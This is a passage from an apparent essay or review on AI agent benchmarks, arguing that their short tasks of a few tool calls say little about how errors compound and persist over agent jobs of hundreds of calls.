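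The tasks are also short. Those in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark take between 5 and 11 tool calls on average, depending on difficulty, and most of Tian and colleagues' tasks involve about four tools. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. Even the pⁿ rule predicts nonlinear compounding, so this conclusion doesn't help a developer extrapolate from a short test to a long job. A fault at the fifth call of a ten-call task can spread through only five more calls, and the agent has the same five in which to notice it. In a job of several hundred calls, a wrong value may sit unused in a file until long after the reply that contained it has dropped out of the agent's context.
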